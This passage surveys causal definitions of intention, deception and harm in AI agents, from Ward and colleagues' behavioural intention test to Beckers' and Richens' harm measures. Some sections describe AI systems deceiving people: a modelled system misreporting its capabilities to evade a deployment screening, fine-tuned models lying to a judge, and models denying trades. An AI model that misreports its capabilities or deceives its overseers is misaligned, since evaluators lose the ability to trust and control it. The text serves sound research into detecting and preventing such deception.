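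The example also shows why ties matter. The algorithm could have made the same profit by showing each user what he liked. The reference set has to leave out this harmless policy, or the algorithm counts as intending nothing.

### Intention and actual cause

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in some context, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. If the decision were not an actual cause, the outcome would have been the same in that context whatever the agent did. Guaranteeing the outcome there would then change nothing, so the minimality condition in the definition of intention would exclude that context.

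This result excludes lucky accidents, but it creates a problem when an outcome has a backup cause. In Frankfurt's story, Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones had not poisoned him. Suppose Jones suspects this but is not sure. In the contexts where Black would have succeeded, Smith dies whatever Jones does. The revised definition therefore implies that Jones intends the death only in the contexts where Black would have failed, even though he poisoned Smith only to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it reasonable to conclude that Jones intended the death, which seems closer to what most people would think.

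### A test that uses only the diagram

An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the causal diagram has a path from its decision through the outcome to its utility. No path leads from Alice's car to anything Bob cares about, so he could not have intended to destroy it. Ward and colleagues also prove that if the diagram has such a path, the agent would intend the outcome under some choice of equations and probabilities.

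The same paths identify *instrumental control incentives*, which Tom Everitt and colleagues defined in 2021 to describe the goals an AI system might pursue as means to others. Suppose an agent follows an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and has observed $\mathrm{pa}_D$. As Hammond and colleagues restate the definition, the agent has this incentive over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there is a decision $d$ such that

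$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\big].$$

On the left side of the inequality, $X$ takes the value it would have if the agent had chosen $d$, while the agent's actual decision stays the same. The inequality therefore holds if the agent would gain or lose from controlling $X$ separately from everything else its decision affects.

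An incentive does not imply an intention. Suppose a fisherman thinks there is a 5% chance that exactly nine others will overfish. With the payoffs used earlier, overfishing is his best choice. If he could overfish without changing what happens to the fish, his expected payoff would rise by a further $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. He therefore has an incentive to control what happens to the fish, but he overfishes despite the risk to them, not because of it.

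Such an incentive is also not always a bad sign. Hammond and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person and shares the person's rewards, but has to infer what those rewards are from the person's actions. In the diagram, the robot has an incentive to control the state of the world, as its designers would want.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

Applying these definitions requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to find inside a modern AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test. An investigator records the agent's policy, changes the environment to guarantee a set of outcomes whatever the agent does, and lets the agent choose again. If the policy changes, and guaranteeing fewer of them would not have changed it, the agent intended those outcomes.

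According to their theorem, this test matches the definition based on the agent's own reasons if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible change to the environment and switches policies only when it gains from switching. Exact ties are an exception. If all users were certain to watch anyway, the video algorithm would gain nothing by switching, so it would keep its policy and the test would find no intention. Even a tiny penalty for showing addictive videos would remove the problem.

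The investigator's causal model also has to match the agent's. A man who wrongly believes that his insurance has lapsed will act the same whether or not the insurer would pay.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level. The coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, took the coin and no longer headed for the end, so it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check whether the coin was one of several joint reasons for the first agent's behaviour, because checking every set of outcomes was not feasible.

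They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, by adding a fact to the prompt and checking whether the meaning of the reply changed.

| Situation | Fact added to the prompt | Change in the reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | From urging the user to call for help to recommending aspirin | GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help |
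| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stops hinting | It intended the user to say "banana" |
| The same instructions | The user says "apple" | It keeps hinting | It did not intend the user to say "apple" |

In another version, the instructions stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana", which fits the idea that agents intend the means to their goals.

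The test gave a much less plausible result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated it, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, much as the man in Chisholm's story did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised the subject all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned it openly. On either explanation, the added sentence made an outcome certain but also changed how GPT-4 understood the request or weighed its goals. The verdict is therefore unreliable, though Ward and colleagues do not rule out that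 GPT-4 intended to instruct the user.

More recent work suggests that this problem is hard to avoid. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points during a task on a grid and added a single sentence. Some of these sentences asserted that the model's second choice of action was correct. Among the 201 such cases in the main analysis, the model always switched if it had given its leading action a probability below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. The experiment did not test intention, because these sentences recommended an action without making any outcome certain. But it shows that a sentence can change a model's action without changing its goals or the facts of its situation. A test of intention therefore needs control sentences that are similar in form but do not make the outcome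 certain.

Investigators also have to decide when two replies count as different actions. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that comparing replies word by word is often inadequate, because a language model's actions are only implicit in the text it produces. Their method instead compares high-level features that matter to the user. In the heart attack case, a suitable feature would be whether the reply urges the user to call for help.

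### A measure for agents that act step by step

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach, which *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops further. The approach applies to Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses an action at each step and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

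Let $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching some outcome that any policy under consideration could achieve from a given state, and let $P_\pi$ be the probability under the agent's actual policy. The agent's *agency* and *intention quotient* in that state are

$$\sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

Agency measures how much the agent could affect the outcome. The quotient is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring the outcome about and 0 if it did as much as possible to avoid it. To judge a whole sequence of events, the method averages the quotient over all the states, giving more weight to those where the agent had more agency.

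Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocked the view and the road was slippery. The car's average quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, well below the 0.5 that he required for a verdict. The method then generated similar sequences with different values for the slipperiness, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Three driving policies, which he had written by hand, gave these results:

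| Driving policy | Sequences analysed | Agency | Intention quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intention |

A verdict of intention required a quotient of at least 0.75, and a verdict against it, at most 0.25. Cano Córdoba calls these thresholds arbitrary. In real cases, he argues, they should suit the problem and the standard of evidence, and ideally everyone with a stake should agree on them beforehand. The results match how he designed the three drivers, but he did not check whether people would judge the drivers the same way.

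The quotient does not separate intended results from side effects. Bob's fire was certain to destroy Alice's car, which would otherwise have been safe, so his intention quotient for destroying it is 1, with an agency of 1, the same as for an arsonist who hated Alice. Cano Córdoba acknowledges a related limitation, which is that a car that misreads a speed limit of 30 as 80 will appear to be speeding intentionally. He accepts this because the car endangers other road users as much as one that speeds on purpose, and he describes the results only as evidence of intention. To find out why an agent acted, an investigator still needs something like Ward and colleagues' test, in which the outcome is made certain and the agent chooses again.

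### The fishermen and the patrolling robot

No fisherman intended the fish to die. Suppose we fix the fate of the fish at what it would be if a fisherman overfished. With the payoffs used earlier, holding back would still bring him 1 less than overfishing, so the fate of the fish is not his reason for overfishing. If we add a variable for his catch and fix it at 2, its value when he overfishes, holding back becomes at least as good as overfishing, so he intended to catch more fish.

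The verdict does not depend on how many others he expected to overfish, as long as overfishing was his best choice. It would be different for a man who wanted the fish dead, perhaps because he owned a fish farm, and who overfished only in case he turned out to be the tenth. He intends the deaths in contexts where exactly nine others overfish. But all ninety-nine others did, so although the fish died as he wanted, on the revised definition he did not intentionally cause their deaths.

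Hammond and colleagues apply an adapted version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the two warehouse robots. When robot one moves quickly, robot two's expected payoff is 5 from patrolling and 4 from staying put, but a patrol may obstruct robot one. If the obstruction were certain anyway, staying put would still bring only 4, so robot two does not intend to obstruct robot one. The diagram has no node for whether everything ends up in good repair, so formally robot two intends only to affect its own payoff. Adding such a node makes the result more useful. If good repair were certain, staying put would bring robot two 6, so it patrols to keep things in good repair.

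### What games add

In a game, making an outcome certain may change what the other agents do. Hammond and colleagues keep the others' policies fixed, which can affect the verdict on intention. In the equilibrium where robot two patrols whatever it sees, robot one does better by moving quickly, so it has a reason to do so. If robot two could have adapted its policy, robot one would have got 2 at either speed, and because of this tie it would have intended nothing by moving quickly.

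The individual test can also miss what a group intends. Suppose the hundred fishermen agree to wipe out the fish because the government will then pay each of them compensation worth 50. Each man knows that the other ninety-nine will keep the agreement, so his own catch makes no difference to whether the fish die out. By the individual test, he overfishes only for the larger catch, so none of the men intends to kill off the fish, even though they all planned to.

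One could treat the group as a single agent, as Friedenberg and Halpern do for blame. If everybody overfishes, each man gets $2 + 50 = 52$. If everybody holds back, each gets 51 if only the deaths would happen anyway, 12 if only the larger catches would, and 52 if both would. Only the last equals the payoff from overfishing, so the group intends both. But this calculation assumes that the men acted as a group. In the original story they made no agreement, and each would have preferred joint restraint. A theory of joint intention would have to explain how that case differs from acting as a group. Cano Córdoba considers a single agent and leaves shared intention aside.

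The definitions also barely account for time. Ward and colleagues allow the agent only one decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so they cannot describe an agent that forms an intention, pursues it for a while and then gives it up. This process is central to Bratman's theory. People have limited time and attention, so they settle on plans and stick to them instead of reconsidering everything at each step. Programmers have built agents on this model with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and an investigator can look up what such an agent intends.

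Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a logic of commitment in 1990, in which an agent with a persistent goal keeps it until it believes that it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that this logic has no utilities and cannot express counterfactuals, so it cannot represent their own test of whether another action would have been as good.

Cano Córdoba defines commitment numerically. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point in the sequence onwards, its intention quotient stays above a threshold whenever the outcome is still possible but not yet assured. A committed agent may therefore give up on a hopeless goal, or turn to something else once success is almost certain. Because this measure uses the intention quotient, it too can wrongly classify a persistent side effect as a goal.

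### Intention in law

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) explains that criminal law generally treats intentional harm as worse than harm done knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Some acts are wrong only because of the intention behind them. Competition law, for example, often prohibits conduct intended to drive other companies out of business, and fraud usually involves an intention to deceive. Such laws cannot be enforced against an algorithm if nobody can establish what it intends.

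Ashton and Franklin argue that even an AI agent without a model of the world can have intentions. Such a model-free agent learns by trial and error which action tends to bring a reward in each situation, and then repeats it without predicting the consequences. Ashton and Franklin rely partly on a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which a person intends a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The agent's reward can stand in for the desire, and its training for the belief. They admit that this may be too loose a use of "belief", and conclude that one can judge the agent's intentions only by also considering the environment that trained it. The behavioural test avoids the question of belief, but it requires the agent to adapt when an outcome becomes certain, which a model-free agent may be unable to do without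 further training.

The definitions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and colleagues capture what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the agent wanted the result, at least as a means. Many legal systems also recognise indirect or oblique intent, which Ward and colleagues, following Hal Ashton, define to include the almost certain side effects of what the agent directly intended. By this standard Bob did intend to destroy Alice's car. A causal model can give the probability of a side effect, but the threshold for "almost certain" is a legal question.

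The fishermen example also raises the question of whether the agent's own action made the result more likely. Each man was almost certain that the fish would die whether or not he held back. All hundred would therefore be guilty under a rule that covered every result the agent foresaw as almost certain. If the rule also required his own action to have made the deaths more likely, as the formula for blameworthiness does, no fisherman who was sure that the others would overfish would be guilty. Bob would be guilty under either rule, because Alice's car would have been safe without his fire.

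## Beliefs about other agents, and deception

The common-knowledge assumption in causal games can give a wrong prediction when one agent is mistaken about what another wants. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives the example of a human deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and it reports which it has, truthfully or not. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. The human can see its true capabilities. She gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

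If both sides know all this, the human deploys the system only when its report is true, so the system tells the truth. But suppose the system thinks she is screening for dangerous capabilities. It believes that she sees only the report, and that she gets 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities. It therefore always reports low capabilities. When its capabilities are high, the human sees that the report is false and doesn't deploy the system. An analyst who assumed common knowledge would have predicted an honest report and deployment.

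### Each agent's picture of the game

Foxabbott and colleagues represent such mistakes with a set of subjective models. Each subjective model $S$ contains an ordinary game $\mathcal{M}^S$ and, for every agent $i$, a probability distribution $P_i^S$ over the models in the set:

$$S = \big(\mathcal{M}^S, (P_i^S)_{i \in N}\big).$$

One of the models is the true one. Agents must know their own beliefs, but those beliefs can be wrong.

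The example needs only two models. In $S^H$, the true model, the game is a test of honesty, the human is certain of $S^H$, and the system is certain of $S^A$. In $S^A$, the game is a screening for capabilities, and both agents are certain of $S^A$. Because the models refer to each other, these facts determine what each agent believes about the other's beliefs at every level. For example, the human knows that the system thinks she is certain she is screening for capabilities.

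The usual approach in economics, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s, derives all agents' beliefs from one shared prior. It cannot represent this case because the system gives $S^H$ no probability in either model, so a shared prior would have to give the true situation zero probability.

A Nash equilibrium still exists if the models and choices are finite and no agent forgets anything, but Foxabbott and colleagues find it unsatisfying here. The human's policy has to include choices for the game that exists only in the system's beliefs. Since she is certain that she is not playing that game, her choices in it don't affect her expected payoff, so she could make them by coin toss and still satisfy the definition of equilibrium. The system could then be in equilibrium while expecting someone it considers rational to toss a coin.

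Their alternative cuts off the chain of beliefs about beliefs at a finite depth and solves it from the bottom up. Suppose the system thinks that the human expects an honest report. The solution then takes three steps:

1. In the system's picture, the human deploys it after a report of low capabilities and not after a report of high ones.
2. The system's best response is always to report low capabilities.
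3. The real human foresees this, looks at the true capabilities and deploys the system only if the report is true.

This matches what one would expect the two to do, but the answer can depend on the assumption at the bottom, which the modeller has to supply. Suppose 20% of systems had high capabilities, and the system thought that the human expected it to report low ones in every case. She would then learn nothing from the report, and her expected payoff from deploying the system would be $0.8 - 5 \times 0.2 = -0.2$. She would not deploy it, so the system would gain nothing by lying. The method also requires agents to give some probability to every observation they might make, because otherwise they would have no policy for the observations they had ruled out.

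Mistakes about goals could also explain the empty lake. Suppose every fisherman cares about the future of the lake but thinks the other ninety-nine care only about this year's catch. He expects them all to overfish, so he overfishes too. When everyone's payoffs were common knowledge, the game also had equilibria in which nine men overfished and the fish lived, but these false beliefs make the fish certain to die. Each man sees the others overfish as he expected, so he gets no evidence that year that he was wrong about their goals.

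### A causal definition of deception

False beliefs can arise by accident, or another agent can cause them on purpose. Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors defined deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) as intentionally causing another agent to believe something false that one does not believe oneself. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate this as three conditions. A signaller deceives a target about a statement $\varphi$ if:

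- **Intention.** The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision, so that another policy would have been at least as good for the signaller had that decision been guaranteed.
- **False belief.** The target believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false.
- **Disbelief.** The signaller does not believe $\varphi$.

The definition reads beliefs from behaviour. Let $D$ be an agent's actual decision, and let $D(\varphi)$ and $D(\neg\varphi)$ be the decisions it would make if it observed that $\varphi$ was true or false. The agent believes $\varphi$ when

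$$D = D(\varphi) \quad \text{and} \quad D(\varphi) \neq D(\neg\varphi).$$

Applying this test does not require looking inside the agent. However, an agent that would act the same either way does not count as having the belief, so a person who accepts a lie that never affects his choices does not count as deceived.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The army knows its strength and either defends its position or retreats. An enemy sees this move but not the army's strength, and decides whether to attack. The enemy gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The army gets 2 if the enemy leaves it alone, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

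In one equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only an army that retreats. The army's payoffs are then:

| | Defends | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Strong army | 3 | 0 |
| Weak army | 2 | 1 |

The enemy is right to leave a defending army alone, since the army is strong nine times out of ten. When a weak army defends, the enemy acts as it would if it had seen that the army was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak, so it falsely believes the army is strong. The weak army also intends the enemy to stay away, because it would have retreated and got a utility of 3 instead of 2 if the enemy had been certain to stay away regardless.

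The army defends whatever its strength, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength, even though it knows that it is weak. It therefore meets the disbelief condition, which requires only that the signaller not believe the falsehood. The definition thus also covers someone who says whatever suits him without caring whether it is true.

### Cases that fail one condition

Small changes to the war game produce cases that meet every condition except one.

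In an honest mistake, the signaller shares the false belief. Suppose that avoiding attack adds 2 to an army's payoff, and that defending subtracts 1 if the army is strong and 3 if it is weak. Strong armies then defend and weak ones retreat, so the enemy can infer an army's strength from what it does. Now suppose the commander of a weak army receives a faulty report that it is strong. He defends to keep the enemy away, and the enemy wrongly concludes that the army is strong. The commander believes this too, because he would have retreated if the report had been accurate.

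A signal can also mislead without anyone intending it. Suppose a weak army moves into a fort to get out of the rain, thinking that nobody is watching. The enemy sees the army there, concludes that it is strong and stays away. The army would have taken shelter whatever the enemy was going to do, so it did not intend the enemy's decision. In the army's causal model of the game, no arrow leads from its move to that decision.

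The definition covers only deception that works, so it excludes a lie that nobody believes. Suppose a spy has told the enemy that the army is weak, but attacking a defended position would lower the enemy's payoff by 2, more than it would gain. The army defends to keep the enemy away, and the enemy stays away, but it has no false belief. If the enemy had attacked instead, the intention condition would have failed too, because the army did not intend the attack. Similarly, the AI system in the earlier example tried to deceive the human by reporting low capabilities, but it failed because she could see that they were high.

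### Training agents not to deceive

For a signaller to deceive a target, the path that Ward and colleagues require for intention must run from the signaller's decision, through the target's decision, to the signaller's utility. The lake example has no arrows between the fishermen's decisions, so no fisherman could have deceived another.

Cutting this path during training is one way to prevent deception. In the war game, an army that cannot influence the enemy learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Against the same enemy, this honest policy gives the army an average utility of 2.8, compared with 2.9 for always defending.

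The method also removes honest influence. In another game by Sahbane and colleagues, a signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports it to a target who bets on it. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. With the path cut, the signaller could not affect its own payoff and learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues therefore tested a shield, which checks each new policy for deception in every possible context and keeps the last safe policy if it finds any. The shielded agent learned to report honestly in both games. However, the games had only one round, the target's policy was fixed, and the shield needed a safe policy to start from. Checking every context would soon become impractical in a larger game.

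### Early experiments with language models

Applying the definition to a language model requires a way to find out what the model believes. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues report experiments from the summer of 2023 that distinguish three kinds of belief. A *stated* belief is the answer to a direct question. A *revealed* belief is one that an observer infers from a choice, such as whether the model recommends a banana or an apple to someone who needs potassium. An *accepted* belief is the kind in the causal definition, and the experimenters tested for it by changing a fact in the text they gave the model.

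They first measured whether models gave consistent answers to related questions. On small samples, the original GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-4 exceeded 90% when it could reason at length or sample several answers.

They then fine-tuned models to satisfy a judge that was systematically wrong about fruit, and some of these models contradicted whatever the text stated. One model said apples were high in potassium when the text described them as low, and a poor source when the text described them as high. Because its answers changed with the stated facts but always opposed them, Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that the model was lying. When a model called bananas green whatever the text stated, the test showed no accepted belief, so they turned to revealed beliefs instead. Two scenarios gave opposite results.

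The evidence for lying was anecdotal, and the argument for intention was informal. Hofstätter and colleagues reasoned that training had given the models the goal of seeming truthful to the judge. But a model could produce the same answers by learning to reverse any statement about fruit, without intending to influence anyone's beliefs.

### Whether language models have beliefs

A belief is useful for explaining behaviour only if it shows up in more than one kind of behaviour. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then showed the models prediction market odds and asked them to bet. No model placed more than 79% of its bets on the side its own estimate favoured, and the GPT models often placed fewer than half there. Seeing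 the odds may have changed some estimates, but the models had instructions to bet according to their beliefs.

Newer models are much more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 questions to each model about each of 1,500 cases, 500 from each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or a bet. The researchers assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they fitted

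$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, estimates of $z$ from one kind of answer correctly ordered answers of the other kind 80% to 95% of the time. Asking the best models for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions changed with the wording of equivalent questions.

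These results support using the word "belief" for capable models, but they don't cover models that are themselves deceiving others, the most important case here. The Werewolf questions were asked from the perspective of players with no hidden role to protect. A model that is maintaining a lie may answer direct questions falsely, so its stated probabilities would be unreliable.

It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single line of its reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about the same case several times and sampled several answers from each start. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which start the answer came from, so two copies of a model can hold different beliefs about the same case. This complicates the causal test, because giving a model a different observation may also start a different line of reasoning.

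Passive observation may also fail to show how an agent will act when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work, with the first succeeding in 60% of patients and the second in 40%. Two different causal models fit all the observations. If another drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at a new level, the first treatment's success rate becomes 80% and the second's 20% under one model, but 40% and 80% under the other. Nobody could tell from the AI's past choices which treatment it would now prefer. To find out, an investigator has to change the agent's situation and watch what it does. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) proves that an agent's preferences between interventions can reveal its causal model if those preferences satisfy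 certain axioms.

Deceiving others on purpose also requires some grasp of what they believe. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models match people on static tests of reasoning about others' beliefs, and they represent those beliefs separately from the facts. But they don't reliably use these representations when planning, and often need to be prompted to do so.

### Deception and its lookalikes

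Researchers disagree about how much an agent must understand before its behaviour counts as deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) call deception "strategic" only when an agent chooses an act because of its effect on another's mind. Their contrasting example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining opens doors. The 2023 definition appears to count this as deception, as long as the dog would not whine if the door were going to open anyway, because the dog intends the owner's decision and the owner has a false belief that the dog does not share. The formal conditions do not require the signaller to think about the target's beliefs, although the informal definition suggests that the signaller should.

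*AI Deception* (2025) drops intention altogether. It defines a deceptive signal as one that systematically causes false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the signaller's favour. This definition is easier to test because it involves no claims about mental states, but it would also count an army as deceptive if it regularly sheltered from the rain and accidentally scared off its enemies by doing so.

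Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that treats the whole exchange as fiction may not be trying to mislead anyone. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In one scenario, a model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has to tell the president whether they are secure. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel and described the agent's posture. When they asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

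A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it continued to say so under ordinary questioning. They conclude that Gemini probably believed this, which would make its claim an honest mistake.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that chance alone can produce what looks like a lie. Suppose a machine tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit the trade. A quarter of the time, it will trade and deny having done so. The causal definition of deception correctly excludes this machine, because it would toss the same coins whatever anyone was going to do.

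Shkolnikov compares two kinds of false report that a language model might make about its trades. Denying a trade it made can protect the model's gains, but claiming a trade it did not make brings no benefit. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, the advantage of misleading someone probably contributes to its choice. In experiments on two families of models, some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without this influence. Other tests gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a misleading answer.

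Shkolnikov also argues that such a preference would not show that the deceptive aim originated with the model, since it may come from training or the prompt. The 2023 definition doesn't depend on where an aim came from. That seems right for deciding whether deception occurred, because a hired swindler still deceives people. The aim's origin matters more for deciding how much blame belongs to whoever trained or prompted the model.

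Smith and colleagues think agents that use tools may provide clearer evidence than chatbots. When a chatbot contradicts itself, an observer has only the two statements and often can't tell which one it believes. A coding agent also edits files and runs programs, and these actions can show that it did not believe what it told the user.

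## Harm to another agent

People usually lose something when they are deceived. But one agent can make another lose without harming them, as when a chess player beats a weaker opponent. The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms a person if they would have been better off without it.

The philosopher Ben Bradley found two problems with this account so serious that in 2012 he proposed giving up the notion of harm. One is preemption. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The other is telling harm apart from a failure to benefit. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would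 have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him.

### A default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, solve the two problems separately. For preemption, they replace the but-for comparison with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of cause, in a contrastive form: doing $x$ rather than $x'$ causes outcome $o$ rather than $o'$. For failures to benefit, they add a default utility $d$, the level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. If $u$ is the affected agent's utility, an act $x$ with outcome $o$ harms the agent when two conditions hold:

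- **H1.** The outcome is worse than the default: $u(o) < d$.
- **H2.** For some alternative $x'$ and some better outcome $o'$, doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The act *strictly* harms the agent if a further condition holds for the same alternative:

- **H3.** $u(o) \leq u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that $x'$ would have led to with no other variable held fixed.

Batman's heart attack harmed him, assuming that the default is being alive, because he lives if we remove the heart attack and hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. Batman did not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs if Robin's default is to have no clubs, because H1 fails. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him a new set every season. The default could then include the clubs, in which case keeping them would harm Robin. Similarly, a customer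 who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters don't expect one.

H2 is necessary because the default may be unattainable. An operation that can only give a patient temporary relief leaves her below the default of good health, but it does not harm her if nothing better was possible.

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They expect reasonable people to disagree about it, for instance over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life. They regard the freedom to choose different defaults as an advantage. Their definition makes it clear that such a disagreement is about the default, but it cannot settle which default is right.

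### The car and the fence

Bob is in a self-driving car when a stationary car appears ahead. His car would hit it within 8 seconds, and the manufacturer's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to take over. His car steers into the safety fence instead, injuring Bob. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

Let $C$ be 1 if there is a stationary car ahead and $F$ be 1 if Bob's car steers into the fence. Let $FH$ and $CH$ be 1 if it hits the fence and the stationary car respectively. The equations are

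$$F = C, \qquad FH = F, \qquad CH = C \times (1 - FH).$$

If Bob's default is 1, H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, we hold $CH$ at its actual value of 0 and set $F$ to 0. The car then hits nothing and Bob is unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him. But H3 fails. If we hold nothing fixed and the car does not steer, it hits the stationary car and leaves Bob with 0. The harm was therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

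Bob replies that the car should have alerted him. He thinks he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. We represent the alert by letting $F$ take a third value, 2. If Bob is right about his driving, an alert would have left him with a utility of 1. H3 then holds for this alternative, and the car strictly harmed him. If he is wrong and would have crashed into the stationary car, the new option does not change the verdict. The parties therefore disagree about Bob's reactions, and about whether a manufacturer may omit an option from the model because it did not build that option into the car.

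### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the comparison at the heart of the simple account, but make it with a chosen default action $\bar a$, which need not be doing nothing. Leaving out background facts such as a patient's medical history, the harm done by action $a$ with outcome $y$ is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} \Pr(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\big(0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\big).$$

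To measure harm, we compare the utility of what actually happened with the utility of what would probably have happened under the default action in the same case, and count only the losses. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped.

The main example from Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate. If the default is no treatment, and patients' responses to the disease and the drugs are independent, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone it fails to save would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, because it kills 20% of the half who would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically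 prefer Treatment 1.

They prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that only maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make an agent averse to harm, they have it maximise

$$V = U - \lambda h,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm receives.

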